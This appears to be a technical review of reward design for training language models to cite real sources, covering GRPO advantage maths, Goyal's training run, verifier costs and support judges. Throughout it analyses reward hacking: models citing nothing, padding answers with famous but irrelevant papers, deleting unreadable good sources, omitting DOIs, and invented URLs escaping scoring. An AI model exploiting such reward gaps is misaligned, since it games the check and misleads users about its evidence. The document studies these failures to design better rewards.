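*ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. For example, four rollouts with valid shares of 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 score −2, −1.25, −0.5 and 0.25 under Goyal's first term. Whether the reward is the valid share or Goyal's term, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A penalty of 10 would produce the same advantages.

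So among answers that cite something, the double penalty has no effect on its own. Whether a score is above zero doesn't matter either, because GRPO compares each answer only with the rest of its group. Goyal refers to a standardized advantage, which suggests that the training divided by the standard deviation. Some variants of GRPO skip that division, including Dr. GRPO, which Chen and colleagues follow in only subtracting the average. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the difference that changes what these methods optimise. Without the division, Goyal's penalty would make each advantage from the first term three times as large, which would mainly make the training steps bigger.

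The penalty does matter when the reward contains other terms, because it triples the valid share's weight relative to them. Suppose one answer has a source for every sentence and 80 percent of its references are valid, while another has sources for half its sentences, all of them valid. If the coverage term had a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first answer would score higher under the plain share, 0.80 to 0.75. With the double penalty, the second would score higher, 0.75 to 0.40. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one part of a summed reward can reverse GRPO's preference in this way, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that the part with the largest scale can dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

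With Goyal's actual weight of 0.1, coverage has very little influence. A ten-sentence answer that cites one certain reference, in one sentence, scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. If the model instead gives every sentence a reference and nine of the ten are valid, the score is 0.70. The fully cited answer matches the single-reference answer only if at least 97 percent of its references are valid. In Goyal's tests before training, the few answers that scored above zero cited 2.5 references on average, compared with 7.2 across all answers.

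### When citing nothing scores higher

An answer without citations always scores −1. An answer with citations scores less than that, ignoring coverage, when

3*v* − 2 < −1, or equivalently *v* < 1/3

The coverage term can raise this limit to almost 0.37. The fixed score of −1 therefore removes the incentive to cite nothing only for a model that can get at least about a third of its references right. Goyal's model averaged −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so it would have scored higher at both points by citing nothing.

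The model may not discover that leaving out citations can earn a higher reward. GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the sampled rollouts, so if every rollout cites several works, it cannot reinforce answers without citations. Once such answers appear, training will favour them on any question where the other rollouts have mostly invalid references.

A larger penalty makes the problem worse. If an uncited answer scores −1, it beats an answer with citations whenever

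*v* < (λ − 1)/(λ + 1)

With λ = 1 this never happens. With λ = 2 the limit is 1/3, and with λ = 3 it is 1/2. The double penalty doesn't change which of two valid shares scores higher, but it creates the incentive to cite nothing.

Developers could lower the score for an uncited answer to −2.1, the minimum of Goyal's reward. An uncited answer would then never score higher than a cited one, but a model with no relevant work to cite would lose no reward by inventing one. The identifier reward used by Shao and colleagues similarly gives zero both to an answer without citations and to one whose identifiers are all invalid. This is less risky for their agent because the software can remove invalid identifiers.

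Raising the score for an uncited answer to zero has the opposite effect. With λ = 2, citing then earns a higher expected reward than not citing only if at least two thirds of the references are likely to pass. This threshold is reasonable, but a model that invents most of its references at the start of training could learn to stop citing before it learns which references it remembers correctly.

Something similar has happened with short-answer questions. KnowRL, one of five training methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 1, which again means *p* > 2/3. The reproduction avoided excessive refusals with an initial stage of fine-tuning on examples and a changed learning rate. In every run that skipped that stage or used the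 released learning rate, the model ended up refusing to answer. The result depended on the training settings as well as the reward, so the threshold alone isn't enough to predict whether a model will stop citing.

### Scoring the helmet answer

The next table applies Goyal's first term to the helmet answer and edited versions of it, leaving out coverage. One column uses the careful verifier. The other uses a verifier that accepts any page that opens, so it passes A, D and F and fails B, C and E.

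| Change to the answer | Careful verifier | Accepts any page that opens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 |
| Delete E, the invented URL | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Delete D, the irrelevant page | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Delete B, the archived accident report | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Correct the DOI in F | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the careful verifier, deleting the invented source leaves four valid citations and one invalid, which gives (4 − 2)/5 = 0.4. Deleting the page on road resurfacing leaves three valid and two invalid, which gives (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2. The irrelevant page adds as much to the reward as the accident report does, so the reward would train the model to keep both.

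The second verifier also gives the agent a reason to remove good evidence. Deleting the accident report raises the score by 0.3, as much as deleting the invented URL, while correcting the DOI in F earns nothing because the wrong DOI already opens a page. The careful verifier rewards that correction with 0.5, but if it falls back on a title search when a citation has no DOI, as Goyal's does, removing the DOI earns the same amount. A model that can't recall the right DOI is then better off leaving it out than guessing.

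### Padding with famous works

Models reproduce references to famous works most accurately, so their safest citations are landmark papers, whether or not they bear on the question. Suppose the agent adds four well-known medical papers to the helmet answer, all correctly cited but none about helmets. Eight of its ten citations are now valid, and Goyal's first term rises from 0 to 0.4. Deleting the invented URL would have raised the term by the same amount, but adding papers leaves that URL in the answer, along with the wrong DOI and four irrelevant papers.

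Padding raises the sum from 0 to 4 and the plain share from 0.67 to 0.80. Only the gate doesn't reward it, because the two faulty citations still fail. The share rises most for answers in which few references pass, since an extra reference raises it only if it is more likely to pass than the ones already there. A model that can tell which of its references are doubtful does better by deleting them, but one that can't tell can still raise its share by adding references that are likely to pass.

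A model can also raise its reward by swapping a relevant work for a famous one. Replacing a helmet article that has a 50 percent chance of passing with a landmark paper that has a 95 percent chance raises the expected valid share of a six-reference answer by 0.075 and Goyal's score by about 0.23. Goyal saw the trained model move towards prominent journals, although many of the papers it cited from them were relevant.

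Rewards for factual claims have produced padding too. Early in their work, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. They later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five different versions of the reward. The table compares three of the resulting models with the original:

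| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Smoothed share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Smoothed share and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Smoothed share and comparison with the original answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Of these three models, the one also rewarded for the number of supported claims had the highest share of supported claims and the most per answer, but the model judge rated its answers lowest. Chen and colleagues found that it had added true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. Asking a model during training whether the new answer was better than the original largely solved this. The same comparison could also reduce padding with irrelevant citations, but it needs a judge that reads the answer, so it is less simple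 than an existence check.

Amatya and colleagues found that even with the comparison included, this reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer. Their evidence that models learn to exploit this during training is weaker, because such claims appeared in roughly two fifths of the long answers from every method that still produced long answers, and the reproduction of this method used only a tenth of the original training steps.

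### The gate

A gate gives no credit unless every citation passes, so a model can't offset an invented reference by adding real ones. If an answer has *N* references and each passes independently with probability *p*, the expected reward is *pᴺ*. Each additional citation lowers it unless that citation is certain to pass. Developers also have to decide how to score an answer with no citations, because it gets full marks if the rule is only that no citation may fail.

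Su and colleagues use a similar rule for their reviewing agents, which lose a point if any reference is missing from the search log. They also require a minimum number of references, which limits how far the agents can protect that point by citing less. The point is one part of a total that includes formatting, tool use and similarity to a human review, and the similarity score alone ranges from −2 to +2. A good review with an invented reference can therefore outscore a poor one whose references are all real. To prevent this, the developers would have to set the whole reward to its minimum when a citation fails.

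The gate is very sensitive to false rejections. If the verifier wrongly rejects 7.7 percent of real references, an answer with ten real references passes only 45 percent of the time, and one with twenty passes 20 percent. The rule suits Su and colleagues because their verifier compares references with a complete log of what the agent retrieved. It would work badly with a verifier that searches incomplete catalogues.

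*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a gate for factual claims, giving 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. It argues that this signal is less noisy than a graded score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, calls the signal sparse but robust. The argument doesn't transfer easily to citations, because missing evidence causes a different error. A false claim can pass if the retrieved documents don't mention it, since the verifier finds no contradiction, whereas a real citation fails if the catalogue doesn't contain the cited work.

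### Groups with equal or nearly equal scores

The model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes this for groups in which every answer is correct, but it is also true when every answer fails. On Goyal's evaluation questions, the share of these tied groups fell from 10 to 2 percent during training.

The gate produces many more ties than the share does. Suppose each answer has six references, each with an even chance of passing. Only one answer in 64 passes the gate, so in 88 percent of groups of eight, every answer scores zero. The share would nearly always differ between answers, because some would have two valid references and others four. Late in training, the gate produces ties because every answer in a group passes. If each reference passes 99 percent of the time, this happens in about 62 percent of groups.

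Near-ties can be worse than ties, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. Suppose four sampled answers cite only invented references and leave 0, 20, 40 and 60 percent of their sentences uncited. Goyal's reward gives them −2.00, −2.02, −2.04 and −2.06. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as for the four answers whose valid shares ranged from 0 to 0.75, so training most strongly reinforces the answer that attaches an invented reference to every sentence.

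Reducing the weight of the coverage term from 0.1 to 0.001 would not help, because the advantages stay the same as long as nothing else differs. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in groups of agents that all fail their main task, where a small extra reward can dominate the advantage whatever its weight. Developers could avoid it here by giving credit for coverage only when a sentence has at least one valid citation, which would make all four answers tie.

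The effect of verifier errors grows in the same way. Suppose eight rollouts each cite ten real works, and the verifier wrongly rejects one of the 80 references. Seven answers have a valid share of 1 and the other has 0.9. A formula in *ViRA* gives the answer with the rejected reference an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. The values would be the same if all ten of that answer's references had been fabricated.

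*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on recommendation systems, finds the same problem with noisy rewards and compares the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead. Small differences then have small effects when rewards elsewhere in the batch vary more. Subtracting the average without dividing also works. The unlucky answer's advantage is then −0.09 under the plain share and −0.26 under Goyal's formula, because the double penalty triples the effect of the verifier's mistake.

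## How much fabrication the check removes, and at what cost

According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, an existence check alone catches most total fabrications. That claim is about an examiner looking up the references in a finished dissertation. Using the check in training is harder, because the model has to invent fewer references in answers that nobody has checked. A check can be accurate and easy to run but still have little effect as a reward, so the two uses need separate evidence.

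### Goyal's training run

Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B to cite medical literature from memory, with a reward that counts each failed reference twice. The model had no search tool, so it could improve only by recalling real references more often or leaving out doubtful ones. Training used 1,479 questions about COVID-19, one per step, with four rollouts each. The test used 40 medical questions from a different collection, with four answers each.

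The first run used 1,000 of the training questions and gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. When the results stopped improving after step 750, Goyal returned to that checkpoint and trained on the remaining 729 questions at a constant rate. The table's counts of valid and invalid references are calculated from Goyal's failure rates and average reference counts.

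| Training step | References that fail | Valid per answer | Invalid per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.5% | 1.05 | 6.19 |
| 250 | 81.6% | 1.40 | 6.21 |
| 500 | 81.0% | 1.39 | 5.94 |
| 750 | 76.7% | 1.79 | 5.91 |
| 1,000 (falling rate) | 79.2% | 1.59 | 6.05 |
| 1,000 (constant rate) | 77.8% | 1.70 | 5.94 |
| 1,250 (constant rate) | 79.2% | 1.56 | 5.96 |
| 1,479 (constant rate) | 79.7% | 1.57 | 6.15 |

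At step 750, the 160 test answers contained 287 valid references, up from 168. The number of invalid references barely declined, and the answers still averaged about six each. The extra valid references alone would have lowered the failure rate to 77.6 percent, so they account for nearly all of the improvement.

Goyal treats the steady number of references as a sign that the model didn't game the reward by citing less. It also means the model didn't learn to omit references it was likely to get wrong, although doing so would have raised its score.

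The decline after step 750 is too small to be statistically clear, but a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model also peaked at that step. Goyal tested and rejected two explanations: that the models became less cautious in their wording, and that the rewards within each group became more alike. Goyal favors a third explanation, still untested, that the model gradually drifted from its original state and lost some of its memory of real references.

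An untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a failure rate of 68.5 percent on the same questions. Training the 8-billion-parameter model therefore closed about half of the gap between it and the larger model. Goyal did not have the computing resources to train the larger model.

### Missing DOIs and the audit for gaming

The share of references with a DOI fell from 54 to 14 percent. Goyal's verifier can reject a real work if its DOI leads to another title, but it doesn't penalize a missing DOI. The model could therefore have raised its score by leaving out wrong DOIs, without recalling any more real works.

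Goyal's example answers about irritable bowel syndrome show how this could happen. All eight of the untrained model's references had DOIs, and four failed because the DOI belonged to a different paper. The trained model left out the DOIs, and five of its nine references passed. One of the trained model's four failures was a Gastrointestinal Society web page, which a scholarly catalogue might not list even if it exists. Deleting the DOIs from all the untrained model's answers and running the verifier again would show how much of the overall gain comes from omitting them, but Goyal doesn't report such a test.

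Goyal audited the answers for six signs of gaming. The five most reused references made up 1.6 percent of all citations both before training and at step 750. About 10 percent of references were duplicates throughout, citation numbers always matched the reference list, and no sentence had four or more citations.

The fifth test looked at answers with positive scores, which numbered only three of 160 before training (1.9 percent) and four of 160 at step 750 (2.5 percent). They cited 2.5 references on average before training and 7.5 at step 750. Goyal takes this increase as strong evidence that the model was earning its reward honestly, but it rests on only seven answers. The sixth test is more informative because it involves more answers. The share of answers in which every reference failed fell from 39 percent (about 62 answers) to 28 percent (about 45).

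### How far to trust the result

This was a course project with one run per setting. Goyal used the same 40 questions to choose the best checkpoint and to report its performance, which probably inflates the result a little. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, treats the 160 answers as independent, although each question has four. A cruder test that counts each question once still favours a real improvement, since scores rose on 30 of the 40 questions. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about once in 450 times.

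The verifier's accuracy is less certain. Goyal tested it on 47 references, and it accepted no fabricated ones. It passed 35 and wrongly rejected about 7.7 percent of the real ones, which implies that only about nine were fabricated. With so few, the true false-acceptance rate could be as high as 28 percent. Even a 5 percent rate would add about 0.3 false passes to an answer with six fabricated references, compared with a total gain from training of about 0.74 valid references per answer.

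### Models with search that check their own links

Rao and colleagues got much lower failure rates without training. They gave their link checker, urlhealth, to three models that could search the web, and let the models revise their answers over several rounds. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search and check links in the same turn. Google's interface doesn't allow this, so Gemini 2.5 Pro searched first and checked its links in a second turn. The comparison is limited to 435 ExpertQA questions, partly because the Claude experiment reached a monthly usage limit.

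The paper gives two sets of results that don't agree. The first two columns below show the failure rates from its text, and the other columns come from its table of outcomes.

| Model | Failing before | Failing after | Likely hallucinated | Dead | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 20.2% |

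If the table and the text measured the same links, the table's likely hallucinated and dead links would add up to the text's failure rate after the check. For GPT-5.1 they add up to 2.4 percent, four times the text's rate. The table's percentages are shares of all the URLs each model proposed, while the text's rates cover final answers, so the table may include bad links that the model later removed. This would explain the higher totals for GPT-5.1 and Gemini. It doesn't easily explain why Claude's total is lower than the text's rate, because Claude would have to have dropped more than a third of its proposed URLs while keeping nearly all the bad ones.

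The rates before checking are also doubtful. GPT-5.1's 16.0 percent is almost twice its rate on the full question set, where Rao and colleagues counted all Reddit links as live. For the full set, they took URLs from the search tools' records, which yielded 46.4 URLs per question for GPT-5.1, compared with 11.1 in the experiment with the checker. If the 16.0 percent was also based on search records, some of the drop comes from comparing every page a search returned with the few that the model cited.

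In the browser audit described earlier, between 8.5 and 13.5 percent of each model's undecided links were dead. If the same shares apply here, these links add 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to the table's figures, giving failure rates of roughly 2 percent for Gemini and Claude and 4.6 percent for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's improvement would still be large, but the claim that all three models ended below 1 percent is too strong. These rates also include real pages that had gone offline, so they don't measure fabrication alone.

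A checker helps only if the model acts on its results. In a preliminary experiment, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 hallucinated URLs remained, and 7.5 percent of the links in the model's final answers failed.

*L-MARS* (2025) reports a similar result for a legal research agent that can replace bad links automatically. With replacement on, 0.9 percent of the agent's citations were unreachable, compared with 2.3 percent when it only marked the claims as failed.

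### Why search makes such a difference

A model with search can replace a bad link with one from its results, while a model that relies on memory has to guess again. Suppose a share *q* of references fail, the checker catches every failure, and each replacement is as likely to fail as the original. After *n* replacements,

*remaining failure rate = qⁿ⁺¹*

If *q* is 0.16, as it is for GPT-5.1, one replacement lowers the failure rate to 2.6 percent and two lower it to 0.4 percent. For Goyal's untrained model, *q* is 0.855, and 62 percent would still fail after two replacements. Getting below 1 percent would take about 30 attempts per reference if every guess were independent, and more if the model repeated its mistakes, as GPT-5-nano did with its links.

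The checker also gives more specific feedback than Goyal's reward, because it identifies the link that failed while the model can still change the answer. The reward is one number per answer, and each answer has about seven references, so it doesn't show which were real or what the correct details would have been. A model can learn from it to favour works it remembers well, but practice on COVID-19 questions is unlikely to teach it a title it never learned, such as that of a paper on irritable bowel syndrome.

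Other evidence suggests that memory is the main limit. Rao and colleagues cite a medical study in which models without web access gave valid URLs only 40 to 70 percent of the time. That study is only loosely comparable to Goyal's experiment, because the models differ greatly in size and it tested URLs rather than bibliographic references. A small model with search might gain much less than GPT-5.1 did.

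### Training compared with checking afterwards

Goyal's main argument for training is that a model with better recall doesn't need a search index when it answers. Search takes time and computing resources, and it exposes the model to unreliable or deliberately false pages. A trained model also keeps what it has learned when it runs without tools.

A filter would remove fabricated references far more effectively than Goyal's training does. It would run the same verifier on each finished answer and delete every reference the verifier detects as invalid. This would leave the untrained model with 1.05 references per answer and the trained model with 1.79. No references would remain in 39 percent of the untrained model's answers and 28 percent of the trained model's.

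The filter removes the fabrications, and training increases the number of real references that remain after filtering. However, the filter has to run on every answer the model gives, and it deletes real references that the verifier wrongly rejects. Deleting a reference also leaves the sentence that cited it without a source unless the model revises the answer.

### What the lookups cost

Goyal's check was small enough to run on free services. Each step involved roughly 30 references and took about a minute on one A100, a processor widely used for AI training, so reaching step 750 took about 12.5 hours. Goyal removed one of the three catalogues, Semantic Scholar, because its rate limits were slowing training. Removing it did not change the verdicts on the 47 test references.

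Checking a research agent's citations takes many more lookups. If a training step uses 64 questions with eight rollouts each, and every answer cites 41 sources (the average for OpenAI Deep Research), the verifier has to check 64 × 8 × 41 = 20,992 citations. The table applies the limits in Crossref's *Access and authentication* and OpenAlex's *Authentication*, and the prices in OpenAlex's *Example costs*, to one request per citation, except in the last row.

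| Type of request | Limit per second | Time per step | Price per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossref, DOI | 10 | 35 minutes | Free |
| Crossref, title search | 3 | 1 hour 57 minutes | Free |
| Crossref, paid service | 150 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | By subscription |
| OpenAlex, DOI | 30 | 12 minutes | Free |
| OpenAlex, title search | 30 | 12 minutes | $21 |
| OpenAlex, 100 identifiers per request | 30 | 7 seconds | 2 cents |

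The free Crossref limits apply to developers who supply an email address, and anonymous users get lower limits. Spreading the requests over many computers doesn't help, because Crossref has also applied the limits to each email address since July 2026 (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026). The free title searches for a training run of 1,000 steps would take 81 days. At OpenAlex's prices, the same searches would cost about $21,000, less a free allowance of $1 a day.

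Saving verdicts reduces these totals because rollouts for the same question often cite the same works. If the 328 citations in each group of eight answers named only 100 different works (a hypothetical figure), lookups would fall from 20,992 to 6,400. A step would then need 36 minutes of free Crossref searches, or $6.40 of OpenAlex searches. Saved verdicts help less across questions, since no reference in Goyal's test appeared in the answers to five or more questions. Saved verdicts also help less with fabricated references, since a model may word each one differently.

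The verifier should reuse a verdict only when the details match exactly. *CiteAudit*'s system accepts a citation without a new search if its numerical representation is close enough to that of a verified one. The similarity threshold is 0.92, which could let through a reference with one changed word in the title.

Developers can avoid most of the waiting by keeping a catalogue on their own computers. OpenAlex lets anyone download its full dataset for free, but daily updates require a plan starting at $10,000 a year, according to its *Pricing Overview*. Su and colleagues built a local index of computer science papers for this reason, and report that it cut search delays by orders of magnitude. They warn that slow outside services could cause timeouts that destabilise training.

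The calculation is different for web pages because the verifier has to contact each site. Rao and colleagues used 100 parallel workers for one of their benchmarks. If sites took half a second on average to respond, 100 workers could check 20,992 links in under two minutes. If 5 percent of the links timed out after ten seconds, the check would take about twice as long.

These estimates cover only the simplest version of the check. Naboulsi's database lookups could not verify 35.4 percent of 40,840 citations, partly because one of the catalogues, Semantic Scholar, wasn't available. At that rate, about 7,400 citations in each training step would need a second check. The system in *CiteAudit*, which uses language models and web search, takes 11.2 seconds per ten references, so 7,400 would take about 2.3 hours unless the developers ran many copies in parallel. Reducing false rejections can therefore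 take longer than the original lookups.

### The cost of a model that reads the sources

Judging whether a source is relevant and supports its claim takes even more computation. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as judges of citations. In their method, a plain program checks whether each link opens, but relevance and support each need a model call, so 20,992 citations require 41,984 calls.

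Suppose each call includes 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) from the source. *CiteAudit* lists a price of $0.50 per million tokens for its own system, so reading the sources would cost about $105 per training step. It lists $1.75 per million for GPT-5.2, which would raise the cost to about $367. Neither figure includes the cost of the judge's output. OpenAlex title searches for the same citations cost $21, and DOI lookups are free.

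A more expensive judge may not be worth its price. Leung and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 costs about 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest model they tested. Opus scored higher on factual support, but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped. Reusing saved verdicts also helps less when checking factual support than when checking existence, because the judge has to compare a source with each new claim that cites it.

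### The missing experiment

No published training run appears to test an existence reward on its own in an agent with search. Su and colleagues come closest, but their score for matching references to the search log was one of several rewards, so it may not account for all of the drop in ungrounded references.

Other recent runs combine existence with other qualities in one reward or leave it out. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 60 percent of its citation reward to how well the sources support the text and 40 percent to the structure of the citations. The citation reward in *To Answer or to Abstain* covers completeness and relevance but not existence. Shao and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate existence either, because they switched off their whole citation reward, including its score for support.

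The more links an agent fabricates before training, the more an existence reward could remove. At the measured rates, OpenAI Deep Research produces about 1.4 hallucinated links per answer and Google's agent about 15. Researchers could train two copies of an agent that writes its own URLs, giving only one the reward but otherwise training them identically, then test both with and without a link checker. If the copies did equally well with the checker, the reward would be useful mainly where no checker is available.

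## Real but irrelevant sources and the combination with support rewards

An existence reward gives full credit to any real source, whether or not it is relevant to the claim. In Goyal's training run, for example, one test question asked how cannabidiol (CBD), a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes. The untrained model cited a study titled "Effects of cannabidiol on liver enzymes in healthy volunteers". After 750 training steps, the model instead cited better-known papers on CBD for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

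The reward fell more on this question than on any of the other 39 test questions, so citing famous papers didn't raise the existence score here. Goyal nevertheless presents the example as existence improving while relevance declined. The model may have learned a general preference for well-known literature that raised the reward on most questions, and then applied it to a niche one. If it had cited the same papers correctly, the reward would have given them full marks.

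Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the other sign of drift, rose from 68 to 89 across the 160 test answers. Goyal welcomes the change because experts have examined landmark papers closely, and on an oncology question the trained model cited the relevant immunotherapy trials. The count is weak evidence either way, because the trained model's answers also contained about 6 percent more references and a gap of 21 mentions would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. It also doesn't show whether the papers fitted their questions, and nobody knows how many of the 119 extra valid references helped a reader.

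### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues measured how often working links fail to support the text that cites them. They gave each pairing of a claim and a cited source three separate scores, each either 1 or 0:

- **Link works:** their software can retrieve the page.
- **Relevant content:** a language model judges that the page covers the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact check:** a language model judges that the page backs the claim's facts, numbers and dates. The score is 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves the matter uncertain.

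| Model | Link works | Relevant | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
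| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 link checks failed. But about 6% of its citations led to a page on another topic, like the road resurfacing page in the helmet example, and another 46% led to a page on the right topic that didn't support the claim. A reward for working links could teach this model almost nothing, because nearly every answer would already earn the full reward.

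The link scores are also a poor guide to which models cite accurately. Among the 11 closed models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini have the highest shares of working links but rank ninth and last on the fact check.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could call their tools, from 2 to 150.

| Tool calls | GPT-5.4: link works | GPT-5.4: fact check | Claude Opus 4.6: link works | Claude Opus 4.6: fact check |
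|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude's by 22, while both models kept citing pages that open. An existence reward would give almost the same score to GPT-5.4's answers after 2 calls and after 150.

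Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, since the model has to keep track of more passages. Their method may explain part of the decline. When a citation follows several sentences, their parser attaches it to every preceding sentence that has no citation of its own. If more searching leads the model to write longer passages with one citation at the end, the judge will test that source against sentences it wasn't meant to support. The samples may also be small. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many citations each figure is based on, and Claude's percentages at 50 calls would fit a sample of only 49 citations.

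The main fact-check scores have similar weaknesses. The relevance judge reads only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the fact judge had the same excerpt, it would miss evidence further down. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the fact judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it but don't report how often they agreed with it. The closed models' true support rates could therefore be well above the measured 39 to 77 percent. Even so, parser and judge errors would have to be very common to close a 52-point gap.

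### Whether a support reward makes an existence reward redundant

If training has to include a support reward anyway, the existence reward may be unnecessary. A support reward should already penalise fabrication, because the judge must find the claim in the source's text and a fabricated source has no text.

A support reward can also deny credit for invented sources when a claim has one citation and the judge reads text that software retrieved. In Shao and colleagues' citation reward for DR Tulu, the judge reads the stored passages behind each claim's identifiers. If a claim cites only an invented identifier, the judge has nothing to read, so the claim should earn no credit for support. Reading the text also catches error pages that a link check accepts because they return a success code.

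The argument is weaker when a claim has several citations, because Shao and colleagues join all the passages cited for a claim and judge them together. Suppose a sentence on head injuries cites both hospital statistics that fully support it and an invented identifier. The invented identifier adds no text, so the support score is still perfect, and only the separate score for valid identifiers falls. An irrelevant but real passage in its place would lower neither score. Judging each source separately would solve both problems, but it requires more calls to the judge.

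The argument fails altogether if the judge doesn't read retrieved text. There are three ways this can happen:

- **The judge sees only a title.** A model that invents a title usually makes it fit the sentence, so an invented title can look more relevant than a real one. "Effects of cannabidiol on liver enzymes in healthy volunteers" sounds like good evidence whether or not anybody ran the study.
- **The judge sees the agent's own summary.** The agent can write the claim into its summary of a source it never opened, and the judge will find that the two agree.
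- **The judge relies on its memory.** If it already believes that helmets reduce head injuries, it may accept any source attached to a sentence that says so.

Shao and colleagues, whose evaluation prompt accepts a relevant-sounding title as support, also instruct the judge to return no verdicts if a page is empty or shows an error message. An invented URL usually produces an error page, so the claims that cite it drop out of the score instead of counting against the system. This makes some systems look better than they are in an evaluation, and if the same rule were used in a training reward, it would let the model invent URLs without penalty.

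### Real sources that the judge can't read

Error pages are a problem for support rewards because many belong to real sources, such as the deleted accident report and the blocked journal article in the helmet example. Both support their claims, but the judge can't read either from a live page.

The table applies four rules to the first five citations in that example. The score is the share of counted citations that earn credit. The existence rule confirms the accident report through its archived snapshot and the article through a catalogue. The last rule uses text the agent saw during its search, namely the search engine's stored copy of the report and the article's abstract.

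| Rule when the live page is unavailable | Score | After deleting the invented URL | After deleting the report and the article | If the article didn't support its claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as unsupported | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Leave out as unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credit for existence alone | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Judge the text the agent saw | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

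If unreadable sources count as unsupported, the agent can raise its score by deleting two good sources that can't be read. Onweller and colleagues seem to score this way, because no model's relevance score exceeds its share of working links, as one would expect if an unreadable page also fails the later tests. This scoring is reasonable for readers who want sources they can open, but not as a training reward.

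As with the link check, leaving out unreadable sources also protects invented URLs. Giving credit for existence removes that protection, but an agent could then attach a paywalled article to any sentence, because the judge has no text to check the sentence against.

Judging the text that the agent saw is the best of these rules. It avoids a second request to the website and tests the evidence the agent could have based its claim on. It will still reject some good citations, because an abstract may omit a figure that appears in the full article. Developers could leave such cases out of the score if an existence check has first confirmed the source. A paywalled article would then not affect the score, but an invented one would still count as a failure.

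### Adding the two scores

Shao and colleagues add a support score to their score for valid identifiers:

*citation reward = 0.6 × support score + 0.4 × identifier score*

The support score starts from two judgements about each claim. Recall is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Precision is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. The claim's F1 score combines the two:

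*F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)*

A fully supported claim scores 1 and a partly supported one scores 0.67. A claim whose sources are relevant but don't support it scores 0. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge decides it doesn't need one, and 0 otherwise. The support score is the average over all claims.

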